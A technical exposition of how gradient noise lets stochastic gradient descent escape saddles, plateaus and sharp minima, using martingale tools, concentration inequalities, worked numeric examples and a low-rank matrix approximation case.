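# How noise in stochastic gradient descent drives escape from bad regions, and how escape times are bounded with high probability

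## SGD noise, bad regions and escape times

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the usual way to train neural networks and many simpler statistical models. Training means choosing a list of parameters w that makes the loss L(w), the model's average error on the data, small. Gradient descent (GD) computes the gradient ∇L(w), the direction in which the loss rises fastest, takes a small step in the opposite direction, and repeats. Computing the exact gradient requires a pass through every example, which is slow on a large dataset, so SGD estimates it from one example or a small random batch. The estimate equals the exact gradient on average, but has a random error at each step.

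Near a good solution, this error keeps the parameters jittering instead of settling. But it can help in places where the exact gradient is zero or close to it, although the loss is far from its minimum. GD can stay in such a place for a very long time, while the errors in SGD may push it out. The theory of escape times is about how many steps that takes, and with what probability.

### The update and its noise

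Write w(t) for the parameters after t steps (the iterate) and η for the step size, also called the learning rate. One step of SGD is

w(t+1) = w(t) − η∇L(w(t)) − ηξ(t),

where ξ(t), the gradient noise, is the difference between the estimated gradient and the exact one. SGD draws a fresh batch each time, so the expected value of ξ(t), given everything up to step t, is zero.

The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) writes the noise term for step size η and a batch of B examples as η/B times the sum of each example's gradient deviation from the average. If the deviations are independent with variance s², the displacement from noise has variance η²s²/B per step, or about nη²s²/B over n steps. A steady gradient moves the iterate a distance proportional to nη, so for a fixed distance the accumulated variance is proportional to η/B. This is why *The Anisotropic Noise in Stochastic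 Gradient Descent* (2018) treats η/B as the control on the noise, and why *Accelerating SGDM via Learning Rate and Batch Size Schedules* (2025) proposes small batches early in training, to keep the ratio high, and growing batches later, to drive it towards zero.

The quotient is only a rule of thumb. It implies that doubling both step size and batch size changes nothing, but Ziyin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD*, explain why this scaling law fails when the step size is large or the batch small. The quotient also ignores the direction of the noise. *The Anisotropic Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* relates the noise in neural networks to the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves, and concludes that SGD leaves sharply curved minima much faster than it would with equivalent noise spread evenly over all directions.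 For an escape proof, direction matters more than the total amount of noise, because noise is useless if none of it points along an escape direction, and at some saddles the noise vanishes altogether.

### Four kinds of bad region

A bad region is a set of parameters that a proof must show SGD leaves. Each proof defines its own bad region to suit the model, but most are one of four kinds.

At a *strict saddle* the gradient is zero and the loss curves downwards in at least one direction, as at the top of a mountain pass. GD started exactly there never moves, but a small push with some component in the downhill direction is enough for it to escape, because the slope then amplifies the push.

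A *plateau* is nearly flat in all directions. The gradient is tiny but not necessarily zero, and the curvature is too weak to amplify small displacements much, so SGD has to cross it by a random walk or by accumulating a faint gradient signal over many steps. Plateaus are common in high dimensions, where a random starting direction is almost perpendicular to any given direction the model should learn.

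To escape a *local minimum behind a barrier*, the iterate must first move uphill. The gradient pushes it back after each uphill step, so the noise must outweigh the gradient many times in a row, which is rare. In simulations repeated 100 times for each setting, *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics* (2020) found that escape rates varied exponentially with the sharpness of the minimum, the batch size and the learning rate.

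The *lazy regime* is bad in another sense. The weights barely move from their initial values, and the model behaves like a linear one. The loss may still fall to zero, but theorists object to the solution because it fits the data with whatever features the random initialization supplied. Noise helps if it slowly moves the weights towards solutions with more structure.

### The smallest factorised model

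Many escape theorems concern factorised models, in which the matrix of coefficients is a product of trainable factors, such as XYᵀ. The format saves memory when the matrix has low rank, and it also makes the loss non-convex. Liu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Noisy Gradient Descent Converges to Flat Minima for Nonconvex Matrix Factorization*, treat it as a foundation for problems that include matrix completion (filling in missing entries) and deep linear networks. Shrink both factors to single numbers, with target 1, and the loss is

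L(x, y) = (1 − xy)²/2.

GD adds η(1 − xy)y to x and η(1 − xy)x to y. Both additions are zero only when xy = 1 or x = y = 0.

The origin is a strict saddle with loss ½. The Hessian there has zeros on the diagonal and −1 off the diagonal, so the loss curves downwards along the line x = y and upwards along x = −y.

The minima are the points with xy = 1, which form a curve with two branches. The loss is zero along the whole curve, and multiplying x by any nonzero number α while dividing y by α changes neither the product nor the loss. The curvature across the curve is x² + y², which has its smallest value, 2, at the balanced points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and grows without limit as the magnitudes of x and y become more unequal.

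In *State-Dependent Lyapunov Analysis of Rank-1 Matrix Factorization*, Moon (2026) derives from the linearised update that GD can be stable only at minima with x² + y² ≤ 2/η. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, the limit is 20. The minimum (4, ¼) is within it, but at (5, ⅕) the curvature x² + y² is about 25, so exact GD overshoots the valley and leaves. *Stochastic learning flow* (2026) describes the same effect in a one-dimensional landscape, where a larger learning rate makes the parameter escape a sharp minimum even without batch noise. Someone who sees SGD leave a sharp minimum should therefore rule out the step size as the cause before attributing the escape to noise.

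The saddle is easiest to study through the sum u = x + y and the difference v = x − y. One step of GD multiplies u by 1 + η(1 − xy) and v by 1 − η(1 − xy). Near the origin, u grows and v shrinks. If u starts at exactly zero, it stays zero, and GD with small steps converges to the saddle along the line x = −y.

Those unlucky starts form a line, which has zero area. More generally, Moon recounts that, under suitable regularity conditions, the starting points from which GD converges to any given unstable stationary point have measure zero, so a random start misses them. GD therefore eventually escapes this saddle without noise, but noise is needed to bound the escape time, which for GD grows like log(1/|u|)/η as the start approaches the line. With η = 0.01, GD takes about 1,300 steps to bring u from 10⁻⁶ to ½, and 2,700 from 10⁻¹². Noise with a component along u soon increases |u| to a size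 that doesn't depend on how close the start was to the line.

### Escape times and martingales

The escape time τ from a bad region R is the first step t at which w(t) lies outside R. It is random because two runs from the same start use different batches.

Reasoning about τ requires a record of what has happened so far, called a *filtration*. F(t) contains everything observable by step t, and F(t+1) adds whatever the next batch reveals. A *stopping time* is a random time that can be recognised from this record when it arrives. Oberhauser (2025), in *Probability, Measure and Martingales*, states that the first time a process enters a given set is always a stopping time, and τ is such a time. The last step that SGD spends inside R is not a stopping time, because the record at that step doesn't show whether the iterate will return. Knowing that a visit was the last gives information about later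 noise, which then no longer averages to zero.

A *martingale* is a random sequence whose expected next value, given the record, equals its present value. For a *submartingale* the expected next value is at least the present one, and for a *supermartingale* at most. In gambling terms these are your winnings in a fair, a favourable and an unfavourable game. (The names sound the wrong way round, as Oberhauser admits, but it is too late to change them.)

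Suppose each term of a sequence has finite expectation and is determined by the history up to that step. Doob's decomposition theorem splits the sequence into its starting value, a martingale and a part that is predictable one step ahead. For SGD, this split is already visible in the update, where the accumulated exact gradients are the predictable part and the accumulated noise is the martingale.

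Noise with no preferred direction can still produce progress, which proofs usually measure with a square or another convex function of the iterate. In the scalar model with noise added to u, the expected next value of u² is its current value times (1 + η(1 − xy))², plus the variance of the noise. Near the saddle, both the factor and the variance increase this expected value, so u² is a submartingale there even when u is equally likely to move left or right.

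The main tool for connecting such sequences to escape times is the optional stopping theorem. For a martingale Z and a stopping time τ, it gives

E[Z(τ)] = E[Z(0)],

provided that at least one of three conditions holds. In the version of Valiant and Wootters (2025), in *The Martingale Stopping Theorem, and Applications*, either Z stays within fixed bounds, or τ does, or else τ has a finite expected value and the expected size of each step, given the past, stays below a constant. For a submartingale the equality becomes E[Z(τ)] ≥ E[Z(0)], and for a supermartingale ≤.

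A coin-toss walk shows what the theorem can do. Start at 0, move up one for heads and down one for tails, and stop on reaching −a or b. The position Z is a martingale and stays between the barriers until the stop, so its expected final value is 0. If p is the chance of finishing at b, then

bp − a(1 − p) = 0, which gives p = a/(a + b).

For the duration one needs a less obvious martingale, Z(t)² − t. It is one because the average of (Z + 1)² and (Z − 1)² is Z² + 1, and subtracting t cancels the extra 1. This sequence has no fixed bounds, so the third condition has to do the work, and for that E[τ] must be finite. It is: from any point between the barriers, a + b heads in a row force an exit, so each block of a + b tosses ends the walk with probability at least 1/2ᵃ⁺ᵇ, and the chance of surviving block after block falls geometrically. Optional stopping then gives

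E[τ] = E[Z(τ)²] = a² · b/(a + b) + b² · a/(a + b) = ab.

With barriers at −5 and 10, the walk finishes at the top a third of the time and lasts 50 tosses on average. With barriers at −100 and 100, it lasts 10,000. If heads comes up 55% of the time, the formula that Valiant and Wootters derive for biased walks gives an average of about 1,000 tosses for the same barriers. The average exit time grows with the square of the distance under pure noise, but roughly linearly with even a weak steady push. Escape times from a flat plateau and from one with a faint slope differ in much the same way.

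SGD steps vary in size and depend on where the iterate is, unlike the steps of a coin-toss walk. Liu (2025), in *The Optional Stopping Theorem*, proves a bound that applies to such steps. Let Y be a supermartingale with values between 0 and n, and let τ be the first time it reaches 0. If each step before τ has mean square at least σ², given the past, then E[τ] ≤ n²/σ². The proof uses the sequence Y² − 2nY − σ²t, which is a submartingale until the exit. It starts no lower than −n², and at any later time its expected value is at most −σ² times the expected number of steps taken so far. Comparing the two gives the bound. A positive lower bound on the noise inside the region therefore gives an upper bound on the expected escape time. If the noise can shrink to zero there, the result gives no finite bound.

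### Freezing the process at the exit

Liu's lemma requires its lower bound to hold only before τ, and nearly every escape proof has a similar restriction. Suppose the bad region of the scalar model is the square where |x| and |y| are at most ½. Inside it, xy is at most ¼, so the exact gradient multiplies u by at least 1 + ¾η at each step. This bound need not hold outside the square. The factor is exactly 1 when xy = 1 and falls below 1 when xy is larger, so u then shrinks. The claim that u² keeps growing on average therefore holds until the iterate leaves the square, but fails some time afterward.

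The remedy is to freeze the process at the exit by replacing u(t) with its value at step t or step τ, whichever comes first. The sequence then follows SGD until the exit and stays constant afterward. Freezing preserves the martingale property because the original estimate applies before the exit, and after it the next value always equals the current one. Since τ is a stopping time, the record F(t) shows which case holds. The same reasoning covers submartingales and supermartingales, and the inequality now holds at every step, as the theorems require.

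A stopping rule can also have more than one condition. In *Global Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Some Non-convex Matrix Problems*, De Sa, Olukotun and Ré (2015) track a quantity that tends to rise until the iterate either comes close to the solution or gets too near an unstable fixed point, and they stop at whichever happens first. Optional stopping then bounds the probability of stopping near the unstable point, in the same way that it gave the two exit probabilities of the coin-toss walk. Freezing the process at that time leaves out what happens afterwards. An iterate that has left the region may return, and ruling that out takes a separate argument.

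### Four guarantees

"SGD escapes" can mean at least four things, and they differ a good deal in strength.

*Eventual escape* means that τ is finite with probability 1, which puts no limit on how long escape takes. If we remove the lower barrier from the fair coin-toss walk by letting a go to infinity, the chance of reaching b, a/(a + b), tends to 1, and the expected duration, ab, tends to infinity. In lecture notes, Zhou proves that the walk with one barrier is certain to reach it but takes infinitely long on average. (Optional stopping fails here because the walk always ends at b, so its final value doesn't average to 0.) The measure-zero theorems about saddles also don't bound the escape time. Liu, Li and colleagues note this limitation in the asymptotic result for their own algorithm, then prove a bound for finitely many steps.

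*Bounded expected time* means that the escape time τ satisfies E[τ] ≤ m for some known m. By Markov's inequality, the probability that τ is at least t is then at most m/t. This bound is weak, because it guarantees a failure probability δ of one in a thousand only after 1,000m steps.

*Constant probability* means that SGD escapes within T steps with some fixed probability, such as two thirds. The guarantee doesn't cover the remaining third of runs, some of which may never escape. De Sa and colleagues prove a theorem of this type. Their bound on the failure probability has two parts. The first shrinks as the number of steps grows, by Markov's inequality. More steps don't reduce the second, but a smaller step size does. In practice, one can rerun the algorithm from a new random start if one can recognise success.

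A *high-probability bound* guarantees escape within T steps with probability at least 1 − δ, where T grows only slowly as δ shrinks, often like log(1/δ). Such a bound is sometimes easy to derive. Suppose that from every point of the region, SGD has at least an even chance of leaving within T₀ steps. If it is still inside after one block of T₀ steps, it has at least an even chance of leaving in the next, so the probability of still being inside after k blocks is at most 1/2ᵏ, which is below one in a thousand for k = 10. If the expected escape time is at most m from every point, Markov's inequality gives the even chance with T₀ = 2m. Ten blocks then take 20m steps, compared with 1,000m from Markov's inequality alone. Lecture slides from UC Davis use the same block argument for the biased walk.

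The bound must hold from every point, because a run that has gone wrong may now be somewhere much worse than a typical random start. A bound that relies on a lucky start does not meet this condition, which is one reason to prove results for arbitrary starting points. Liu, Li and colleagues stress this point when comparing their work with an earlier analysis of matrix factorisation. In the earlier analysis, noiseless GD converges with constant probability from a random start near the origin, whereas their noisy version converges from any starting point with probability at least 1 − δ.

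When the block argument is unavailable or too loose, proofs use concentration inequalities, which bound how far a martingale can stray from its starting value. For a martingale whose steps never exceed c in size, the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality bounds the chance of being λ or more away after n steps by 2·exp(−λ²/(2nc²)). With 10,000 steps of size at most 1, the chance of ending 400 or more away is below 0.0007, where a bound from the variance alone gives 1 in 16. Setting the bound equal to δ and solving for λ shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the noise has moved the sequence by less than c√(2n·log(2/δ)), which is where the logarithm in high-probability bounds comes from. Valiant and Wootters (2026), in *Martingales, the Doob Martingale, and Azuma-Hoeffding Tail Bounds*, illustrate the inequality with a gambler at a fair table with a betting limit, for whom the bound holds whatever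 the betting strategy. This generality matters for SGD because the size of its noise depends on where earlier noise has taken it. Freedman's inequality, which Tropp (2011) states and extends to matrices in *Freedman's inequality for matrix martingales*, replaces the worst-case nc² with the conditional variance V(k) accumulated up to step k. For a martingale Y that starts at 0 and never rises by more than r in one step, the chance that there is any step k at which Y(k) ≥ λ and V(k) ≤ v is at most exp(−(λ²/2)/(v + rλ/3)). This bound covers all steps at once, including a random one such as τ, and is much tighter when the noise is usually far below its maximum. Both inequalities assume a limit on the size of a single step. Gaussian noise has no such limit, so a proof for Gaussian noise must first set aside the rare very large draws and add their probability to δ.

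## Escape from a saddle with one unstable direction

To prove that SGD leaves a saddle, we must show that noise moves the iterate far enough for the downward slope to dominate its motion. This requires a lower bound on the effect of noise, whereas concentration inequalities give upper bounds. When the saddle has a single downhill direction, most of the proof consists of analyzing one linear equation.

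Let x be the displacement from the saddle along that direction. The loss there is about −γx²/2 relative to the saddle, where γ > 0 is the downward curvature, and its gradient is −γx. A step of SGD is therefore

x(t+1) = (1 + ηγ)x(t) + ηξ(t).

The draws ξ(t) are independent, with mean zero and variance σ². They have the opposite sign to the noise in the general SGD update, which doesn't change the mean or variance. The bad region is the interval |x| < r. In the scalar factorised model, the sum of the two factors follows this equation near the origin, with γ = 1.

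### The variance and the typical escape time

Applying the equation t times gives

x(t) = (1 + ηγ)ᵗ · [x(0) + η Σ ξ(s)/(1 + ηγ)ˢ⁺¹],

where s runs from 0 to t − 1. The curvature amplifies each draw from the moment it arrives, so early draws count most. With η = 0.01 and γ = 1, the first 100 draws supply 86% of the variance that the bracket will ever have, and the rest of the escape is mostly amplification.

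Start at x(0) = 0. The variances of independent draws add up, and the sum is a geometric series:

Var x(t) = η²σ² · ((1 + ηγ)²ᵗ − 1) / ((1 + ηγ)² − 1).

For small ηγ the denominator is about 2ηγ. Once t is well past 1/(ηγ), the −1 in the numerator is negligible too, and the standard deviation of x(t) is about σ√(η/2γ) · (1 + ηγ)ᵗ. The noise thus acts like a random starting displacement of size σ√(η/2γ), which then grows geometrically. The standard deviation reaches r after about

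(1/ηγ) · log(r√(2γ/ησ²))

steps, which is the typical escape time. With η = 0.01 and γ = σ = r = 1, the square root is √200 ≈ 14.1, its logarithm is 2.65, and the time is 265 steps. (Without the approximations it is 267.)

Halving η to 0.005 raises the time to 599 steps. Each step amplifies the displacement half as much, which alone would double the time from 265 steps to 530. The effective starting displacement falls from 0.07 to 0.05, which adds another 69 steps. Weaker noise adds little time here because σ appears only inside the logarithm, whereas the time to cross a barrier grows exponentially as the noise shrinks.

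### From a typical time to a high-probability bound

At the typical time, a Gaussian iterate is outside the interval with probability of only 32%. For a high-probability bound, note that an iterate outside the interval at step T must have escaped by then, so

P(τ > T) ≤ P(|x(T)| < r).

If the noise is Gaussian, x(T) is Gaussian too. Its density is at most 1/(s√(2π)), where s is its standard deviation, so the right-hand side is at most 2r/(s√(2π)), or about 0.8r/s. Setting this equal to δ and solving for T gives

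T ≈ (1/ηγ) · [log(r√(2γ/ησ²)) + log(1/δ) − 0.23].

For δ = 0.01, the three terms contribute 265, 461 and −23 steps, for a total of 703. A run stays inside the region only if its accumulated noise nearly cancels. The range of accumulated noise that keeps it inside shrinks exponentially as T grows, and the probability of falling in that range is proportional to its width. The number of steps therefore grows with the logarithm of 1/δ, and each tenfold reduction in δ adds 230 steps.

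| Starting at x(0) = 0, with γ = σ = r = 1 | η = 0.01 | η = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation reaches r | 265 | 599 |
| Half of runs outside | 304 | 678 |
| 99% outside | 703 | 1,475 |
| 99.9% outside | 933 | 1,936 |

Probabilists had studied the same problem in continuous time, where a small random disturbance of size ε acts on a smooth flow away from an unstable point. Bakhtin proves in *Exit asymptotics for small diffusion about an unstable equilibrium* that the exit time minus log(1/ε)/λ, where λ is the expansion rate, converges to a random variable as ε shrinks. This variable is a constant minus log(σ′|N|)/λ, where N is a standard Gaussian and σ′ is a scale that depends on the start. For SGD, λ corresponds to γ and ε to σ√η. In the limit, a run from zero takes the typical time minus log|N|/(ηγ), measured in steps. The average of −log|N| is about 0.64, so the mean escape time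 in the example is roughly 330 steps.

Very long stays occur when N is very close to zero. In *Tails of exit times from unstable equilibria on the line*, Bakhtin and Pajor-Gyulai (2018) prove that, for α > 1, the chance of staying longer than α·log(1/ε)/λ is a constant times ε^(α−1). They also show that if the process is still inside after a long time, the remaining wait has an exponential distribution with rate λ, regardless of how long the process has already stayed.

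The reason is a lemma showing that, if the iterate has not yet left a small interval around the saddle, its distribution there approaches uniform. One step of SGD stretches a uniform distribution by a factor of 1 + ηγ, so a fraction 1/(1 + ηγ) of it stays inside the interval. In the example, about 1% of the remaining runs leave at each step, so half of them leave every 70 steps.

### Gradient descent and the starting point

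Without noise, the displacement after t steps is (1 + ηγ)ᵗx(0), and GD needs about

(1/ηγ) · log(r/|x(0)|)

steps. From x(0) = 0.001 that is 691 steps in the example, and from x(0) = 0 GD never leaves.

This formula has the same form as the typical time for SGD, with |x(0)| in place of σ√(η/2γ). *Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (Balsubramani, 2026) combines the two into a single formula that uses the larger displacement. In the example, the two displacements are equal when |x(0)| is 0.07. If SGD starts much closer to the saddle than that, its typical time stays near 265 steps. If it starts much farther away, the noise hardly changes the typical time, although it can still delay a run by pushing it back towards the saddle. Starting at 0.2, GD takes 161 steps, and SGD needs about 330 to escape with 99% probability, compared with 703 when it starts at zero.

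The starting point affects the probability of very long stays even more. In the limit that Bakhtin and Pajor-Gyulai derive, this probability contains a factor that becomes exp(−γx(0)²/(ησ²)) for SGD. At x(0) = 0.2 the exponent is −4, so very long stays are about 55 times less likely than from x(0) = 0.

Balsubramani tested the formula on the loss ½(x² + y²) − ½z², with η = 0.05 and escape at distance 0.1 along z. Without noise, escapes took 1.021 times the predicted number of steps. With noise, the ratio of the mean escape time to the prediction lay between 1.009 and 1.421, depending on the setting. Ratios above 1 are expected because the prediction leaves out the average delay of 0.64/(ηγ) in runs where noise has to start the escape.

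### Escape as growth of an information distance

Balsubramani also interprets the calculation in information-theoretic terms, starting with a Gaussian distribution of fixed covariance centred on the iterate. Reweighting it by the exponential of minus η times the linearised loss, as a Bayesian would reweight a prior by a likelihood, gives another Gaussian with the same covariance and a mean shifted by exactly one SGD step.

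The relative entropy between this Gaussian and an identical one centred on the saddle measures how distinguishable the two are. With unit covariance, its component along the downhill direction is I(t) = ½x(t)². The SGD equation then gives

E[I(t+1) | F(t)] = (1 + ηγ)²I(t) + ½η²σ².

The first term is how the curvature scales the distance, and the second is what the noise adds. In a direction that curves upwards, the scaling factor is below 1 for small step sizes, so the gradient shrinks the distance. In a flat direction the factor equals 1, and only the noise increases the distance.

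This is the submartingale x² from the usual proofs, reinterpreted, and Balsubramani does not claim a sharper escape rate. But the information distance suggests a better measure of progress towards escape. He sums half the squared gradient at each step, counting only the components along directions of negative curvature. Over 144 runs in 50 dimensions, this sum at escape had a coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) of 0.54, compared with 1.19 when the sum included all directions.

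The same analysis covers momentum, which adds a fraction μ of the previous step to the current one. Balsubramani shows that any positive μ raises the growth factor above 1 + ηγ. With ηγ = 0.01 and μ = 0.9, his equation gives growth of about 6.5% per step, compared with 1% without momentum.

An equation for expected values cannot give a high-probability bound, however. As Balsubramani notes, noise distributions with the same mean and covariance give the same expected distance, but their exit times can differ. Suppose that ξ is ±σ√1000 with probability 1/1000 and zero otherwise, so its variance is still σ². After 700 steps, by which time 99% of runs with Gaussian noise would have escaped, about half the runs that start at zero have received no noise and are still exactly on the saddle.

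### Repeated trials

For other kinds of noise, a proof can use the block argument again, now with a general exit probability p instead of an even chance. If SGD leaves within K steps with probability at least p from every point of the bad region, then after m blocks

P(τ > mK) ≤ (1 − p)ᵐ.

Since 1 − p ≤ e⁻ᵖ, it is enough to take m = log(1/δ)/p, rounded up. Summing over the blocks also gives E[τ] ≤ K/p.

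The second and fourth moments of the noise are enough to find a suitable p. Take coin-toss noise, which is +σ or −σ with equal probability. From any start, the mean of x(K)⁴ is then at most three times the square of the mean of x(K)². The Paley–Zygmund inequality, which bounds from below the chance that a non-negative quantity exceeds a given fraction of its mean, gives

P(x(K)² ≥ ½E[x(K)²]) ≥ 1/12.

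In the example, E[x(K)²] is at least 2r² after K = 302 steps, even from the worst start, x(0) = 0. SGD therefore has at least a 1/12 chance of escaping in each block of 302 steps, and the probability that it has not escaped after 53 blocks, or about 16,000 steps, is below 1%.

The true figure is close to the 703 steps for Gaussian noise, because a sum of many small coin tosses is nearly Gaussian. Repeated trials give a larger bound, partly because the value of p is crude and partly because each block starts afresh, ignoring any displacement from the previous one. Even with Gaussian noise, where a block of 400 steps fails at most 21% of the time, repeated trials need three blocks, or 1,200 steps. The direct calculation adds log(1/δ) to the logarithm in the typical time, whereas repeated trials multiply the two. But repeated trials don't need a formula for the distribution of x(t), so they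 can still be used for nonlinear models.

### A curved loss

On most losses the curvature changes with position. Suppose the gradient near the saddle differs from −γx by at most ρx²/2, where ρ bounds how fast the curvature changes. The first step of the proof is to freeze the process once it leaves the neighbourhood where this bound holds.

It then compares SGD with the linear equation driven by the same noise. Each step multiplies the gap between the two by 1 + ηγ and adds at most ηρx²/2. If x grows by a factor of about 1 + ηγ per step, these errors add up to at most about ρx²/(2γ). At distance r the relative error is therefore at most about ρr/(2γ), which is 5% for r = 0.1 and ρ = γ = 1. Bakhtin proves a similar bound in continuous time. When the linear process has moved a small distance δ in the unstable direction, it is within a constant times δ² of the true process.

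A run that lingers near the saddle needs more care, because it keeps adding errors that the curvature then amplifies. If one knows only that |x| stayed below r₀ for K steps, the gap may be as large as

(ρr₀²/2γ) · (1 + ηγ)ᴷ.

But the standard deviation of the linear process, σ√(η/2γ) · (1 + ηγ)ᴷ, grows at the same rate. It exceeds the gap for large K if r₀² is less than about (σ/ρ)√(2γη), so the core can have a radius of order η^(1/4). A run remains in this core only if the linear process ends no farther from zero than r₀ plus the gap, which the spread of the noise makes unlikely.

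In the example with ρ = 1 and r₀ = 0.2, SGD with Gaussian noise starting from any point in the core has a probability of at most about one third of failing to leave within a block of 300 steps. Over five blocks, the failure probability falls below 1%, which completes this part of the proof.

Outside the core, the slope mainly drives the escape. While |x| is below γ/ρ, the exact gradient pushes outwards at least half as strongly as its linear approximation, and noise only occasionally returns the iterate to the core, from which it can escape again. Bakhtin and Pajor-Gyulai divide their proof in the same way, into a small core where noise and drift compete and an outer stage where the process closely follows the noiseless path. They also split long stays in the core into shorter intervals, because the linear approximation becomes inaccurate over a long stay.

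Bakhtin's theorem gives a similar result in any number of dimensions, provided that one direction is more unstable than all the others and the noiseless flow from the starting point converges to the saddle. As the noise shrinks, the exit point converges to one of the two points where the curve leaving the saddle in the most unstable direction crosses the boundary, each with probability one half.

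### Diffusion approximations

To apply continuous-time results to SGD, Hu and Li (2017), in *On the fast convergence of random perturbations of the gradient flow*, replace it with a stochastic differential equation, in which a continuous random disturbance acts on the exact gradient flow. After rescaling time so that one unit corresponds to 1/η steps, the disturbance has size √η. They then use a theorem that Kifer proved in 1981: from the saddle, or from any point that the noiseless flow carries into it, the exit time divided by log(1/ε) tends to 1/γ, where γ is the steepest downward curvature. In steps of SGD, the expected escape time is at most about

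(1/2γη) · log(1/η).

This is the leading term of the typical time from the linear equation, since log √(1/η) is half of log(1/η).

Hu and Li extend the estimate to a loss with finitely many saddles and show that the expected time to get near a local minimum is still of order (1/η)·log(1/η). They need a bound that holds uniformly over starting points around each saddle, because they cannot choose where the process arrives. They make the strong assumptions that the noise acts in every direction everywhere and that every eigenvalue of the Hessian at each saddle is bounded away from zero. The second assumption excludes many factorised models because their symmetries leave flat directions.

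Hu and Li also do not bound the error from replacing discrete steps with continuous time. For the linear equation this error is small (265 steps against 267 in the example), but this is little evidence about losses where the noise depends on the parameters. A theorem about SGD itself therefore still needs a discrete proof or a bound on this error.

### Lower bounds and batch size

The upper bounds leave open whether SGD might escape much sooner. For the linear equation one can rule this out with the martingale x(t)/(1 + ηγ)ᵗ. Doob's maximal inequality bounds the chance that a martingale reaches a given level by time t by its mean square at t, divided by the square of the level. From x(0) = 0 it gives

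P(τ ≤ t) ≤ Var x(t)/r².

At step 150 of the example the right-hand side is 0.09, so at least 90% of runs are still inside.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Pairwise AUC Optimization Needs Corrective Power*, prove a lower bound that doesn't depend on a linear equation. Suppose that before the exit, given the past, the expected step has length at most d and the mean squared step length is at most ν². If leaving the region requires a displacement of at least r, then for every T with dT < r,

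(r − dT)² · P(τ ≤ T) ≤ ν²T.

The proof splits the displacement into drift and a martingale. Drift contributes at most dT, so in a run that escapes by step T the martingale must contribute at least r − dT. Martingale steps are uncorrelated, so the martingale's mean square is at most ν²T, and Markov's inequality then gives the bound.

At the saddle in the example, d = 0.01 and ν² = 0.0002, so at most 4% of runs escape within 50 steps. From 100 steps on, the bound no longer limits this fraction. The bound uses the drift at the edge of the interval for every step, although the drift near the saddle is much weaker.

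Chen and colleagues also derive a bound on the mean,

E[τ] ≥ 3r²/(128ν²),

under the conditions d ≤ 8ν²/r and ν² ≤ r²/32. The first condition fails at r = 1, where the drift is about six times too large. It holds on the smaller interval |x| < 0.28, which the iterate must leave first, and the bound there is 17 steps. In general this approach gives a lower bound of order 1/(ηγ), which misses the logarithmic factor in the true escape time.

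The bound is more informative where there is little drift. Chen and colleagues prove that E[τ] ≥ r²/ν² when there is no drift. If we set γ = 0 in the example, the expected escape time is therefore at least 10,000 steps, compared with an average of about 330 at the saddle.

Larger batches increase the contrast. Averaging the gradient over B independent examples divides σ² by B. With B = 100, the lower bound for the flat region rises from 10,000 to a million steps, but the typical time at the saddle rises only from 265 to 495, because σ² is inside the logarithm.

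Chen and colleagues developed these bounds to explain slow training on a ranking objective. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. To increase AUC, training can compare every positive in a batch with every negative. If the batch has B of each, the variance of the gradient in a fixed direction has the form a/B + b/B². The first term comes from differences between individual examples and the second from interactions within pairs.

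In some regions the individual effects nearly cancel, so a is close to zero. If the drift in that direction is also weak, the lower bound on the mean escape time grows like B² instead of B. Chen and colleagues constructed a one-layer transformer in which a is exactly zero along one trainable direction, although a quarter of all pairs are badly misranked. In their one-dimensional simulation of escape over a barrier, 76% of runs with noise variance of order 1/B had crossed by the end, compared with 3% of runs with variance of order 1/B².

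For trained networks, they expect a to be small but not exactly zero, so the growth with B would lie between the two rates. The bound also covers only movement along the direction that most quickly reduces the loss from badly misranked pairs, and SGD may still make progress along other directions.

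## Low-rank matrix approximation from a random start

At a saddle with one downhill direction, Gaussian noise lets SGD escape in about log(1/η)/η steps, even from the worst start. A random start in a large matrix problem is rarely that bad, but it is still poor. In n dimensions, a random vector's overlap with the direction the algorithm must find (the component of the normalised vector along that direction) is typically about 1/√n, and training has to raise it to nearly 1.

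De Sa and colleagues bound how long that takes. They look for the best rank-p approximation to a symmetric n × n matrix A when the algorithm sees only random matrices Ã whose average is A. They write the approximation as YYᵀ, where Y has n rows and p columns, and minimise

E‖Ã − YYᵀ‖²,

the expected sum of squared entries of the difference. If the p largest eigenvalues of A are positive, the solution keeps them with their eigenvectors and drops the rest.

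### From SGD to repeated multiplication

For one sample, the gradient is 4(YYᵀY − ÃY). Its cubic term makes SGD with a fixed step size diverge from some starts. De Sa and colleagues illustrate this with the loss x⁴/4, on which a step of size α multiplies x by 1 − αx². With α = 0.01 and a start at x = 15, the next three values are −18.75, 47 and about −1,000. A smaller α only moves the region where SGD diverges further from zero, and even step sizes that shrink exponentially fail from some starts. An unlucky series of noisy steps can also carry a run from a good start into that region.

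Their remedy is a step size that depends on the iterate. For p = 1 they take η/(4(1 + η‖y‖²)), and the SGD update simplifies to

y ← (I + ηÃ)y / (1 + η‖y‖²).

The denominator changes the length of y but not its direction, so we can find the direction by dropping the denominator and repeating y ← (I + ηÃ)y. For larger p, the matrix version of the same step size gives Y ← (I + ηÃ)Y, which has the same column space as the SGD iterate. De Sa and colleagues call this algorithm Alecton. After finding the subspace, it estimates the eigenvalues by averaging over fresh samples.

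The main application is matrix completion, where the algorithm observes one random entry of A at a time. Each sample à contains a single entry A_ij, multiplied by n² so that the samples average to A. The update adds ηn²A_ij·y_j to coordinate i of y and changes no other coordinate. If an eigenvector were concentrated on a few coordinates, most samples would miss them, so the analysis assumes that no entry of a unit eigenvector exceeds μ/√n. The proof needs only one condition on the noise, which is that for any unit vector y, the component of Ãy along each eigenvector of A has mean square at most σ_a². Under the assumption on the eigenvectors, this holds with σ_a² = μ⁴‖A‖², where ‖A‖² is the sum of squared entries. This bound doesn't grow with n if μ, the rank and the eigenvalues stay fixed. A rectangular table, such as users by films, fits the same framework as the off-diagonal block of a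 larger symmetric matrix.

### Why no guarantee can cover every start

Take A to be the 2 × 2 diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 1, let p = 1, and suppose every sample equals A exactly. The best solution is y = (2, 0) or its negative, with loss 1. A step of SGD multiplies the first coordinate of y by

1 − 4α(‖y‖² − 4),

so a first coordinate of zero stays zero. From such a start, SGD with small steps converges to (0, 1) or (0, −1), where the loss is 16. These points are strict saddles. Near them the factor is about 1 + 12α, so any nonzero first coordinate grows.

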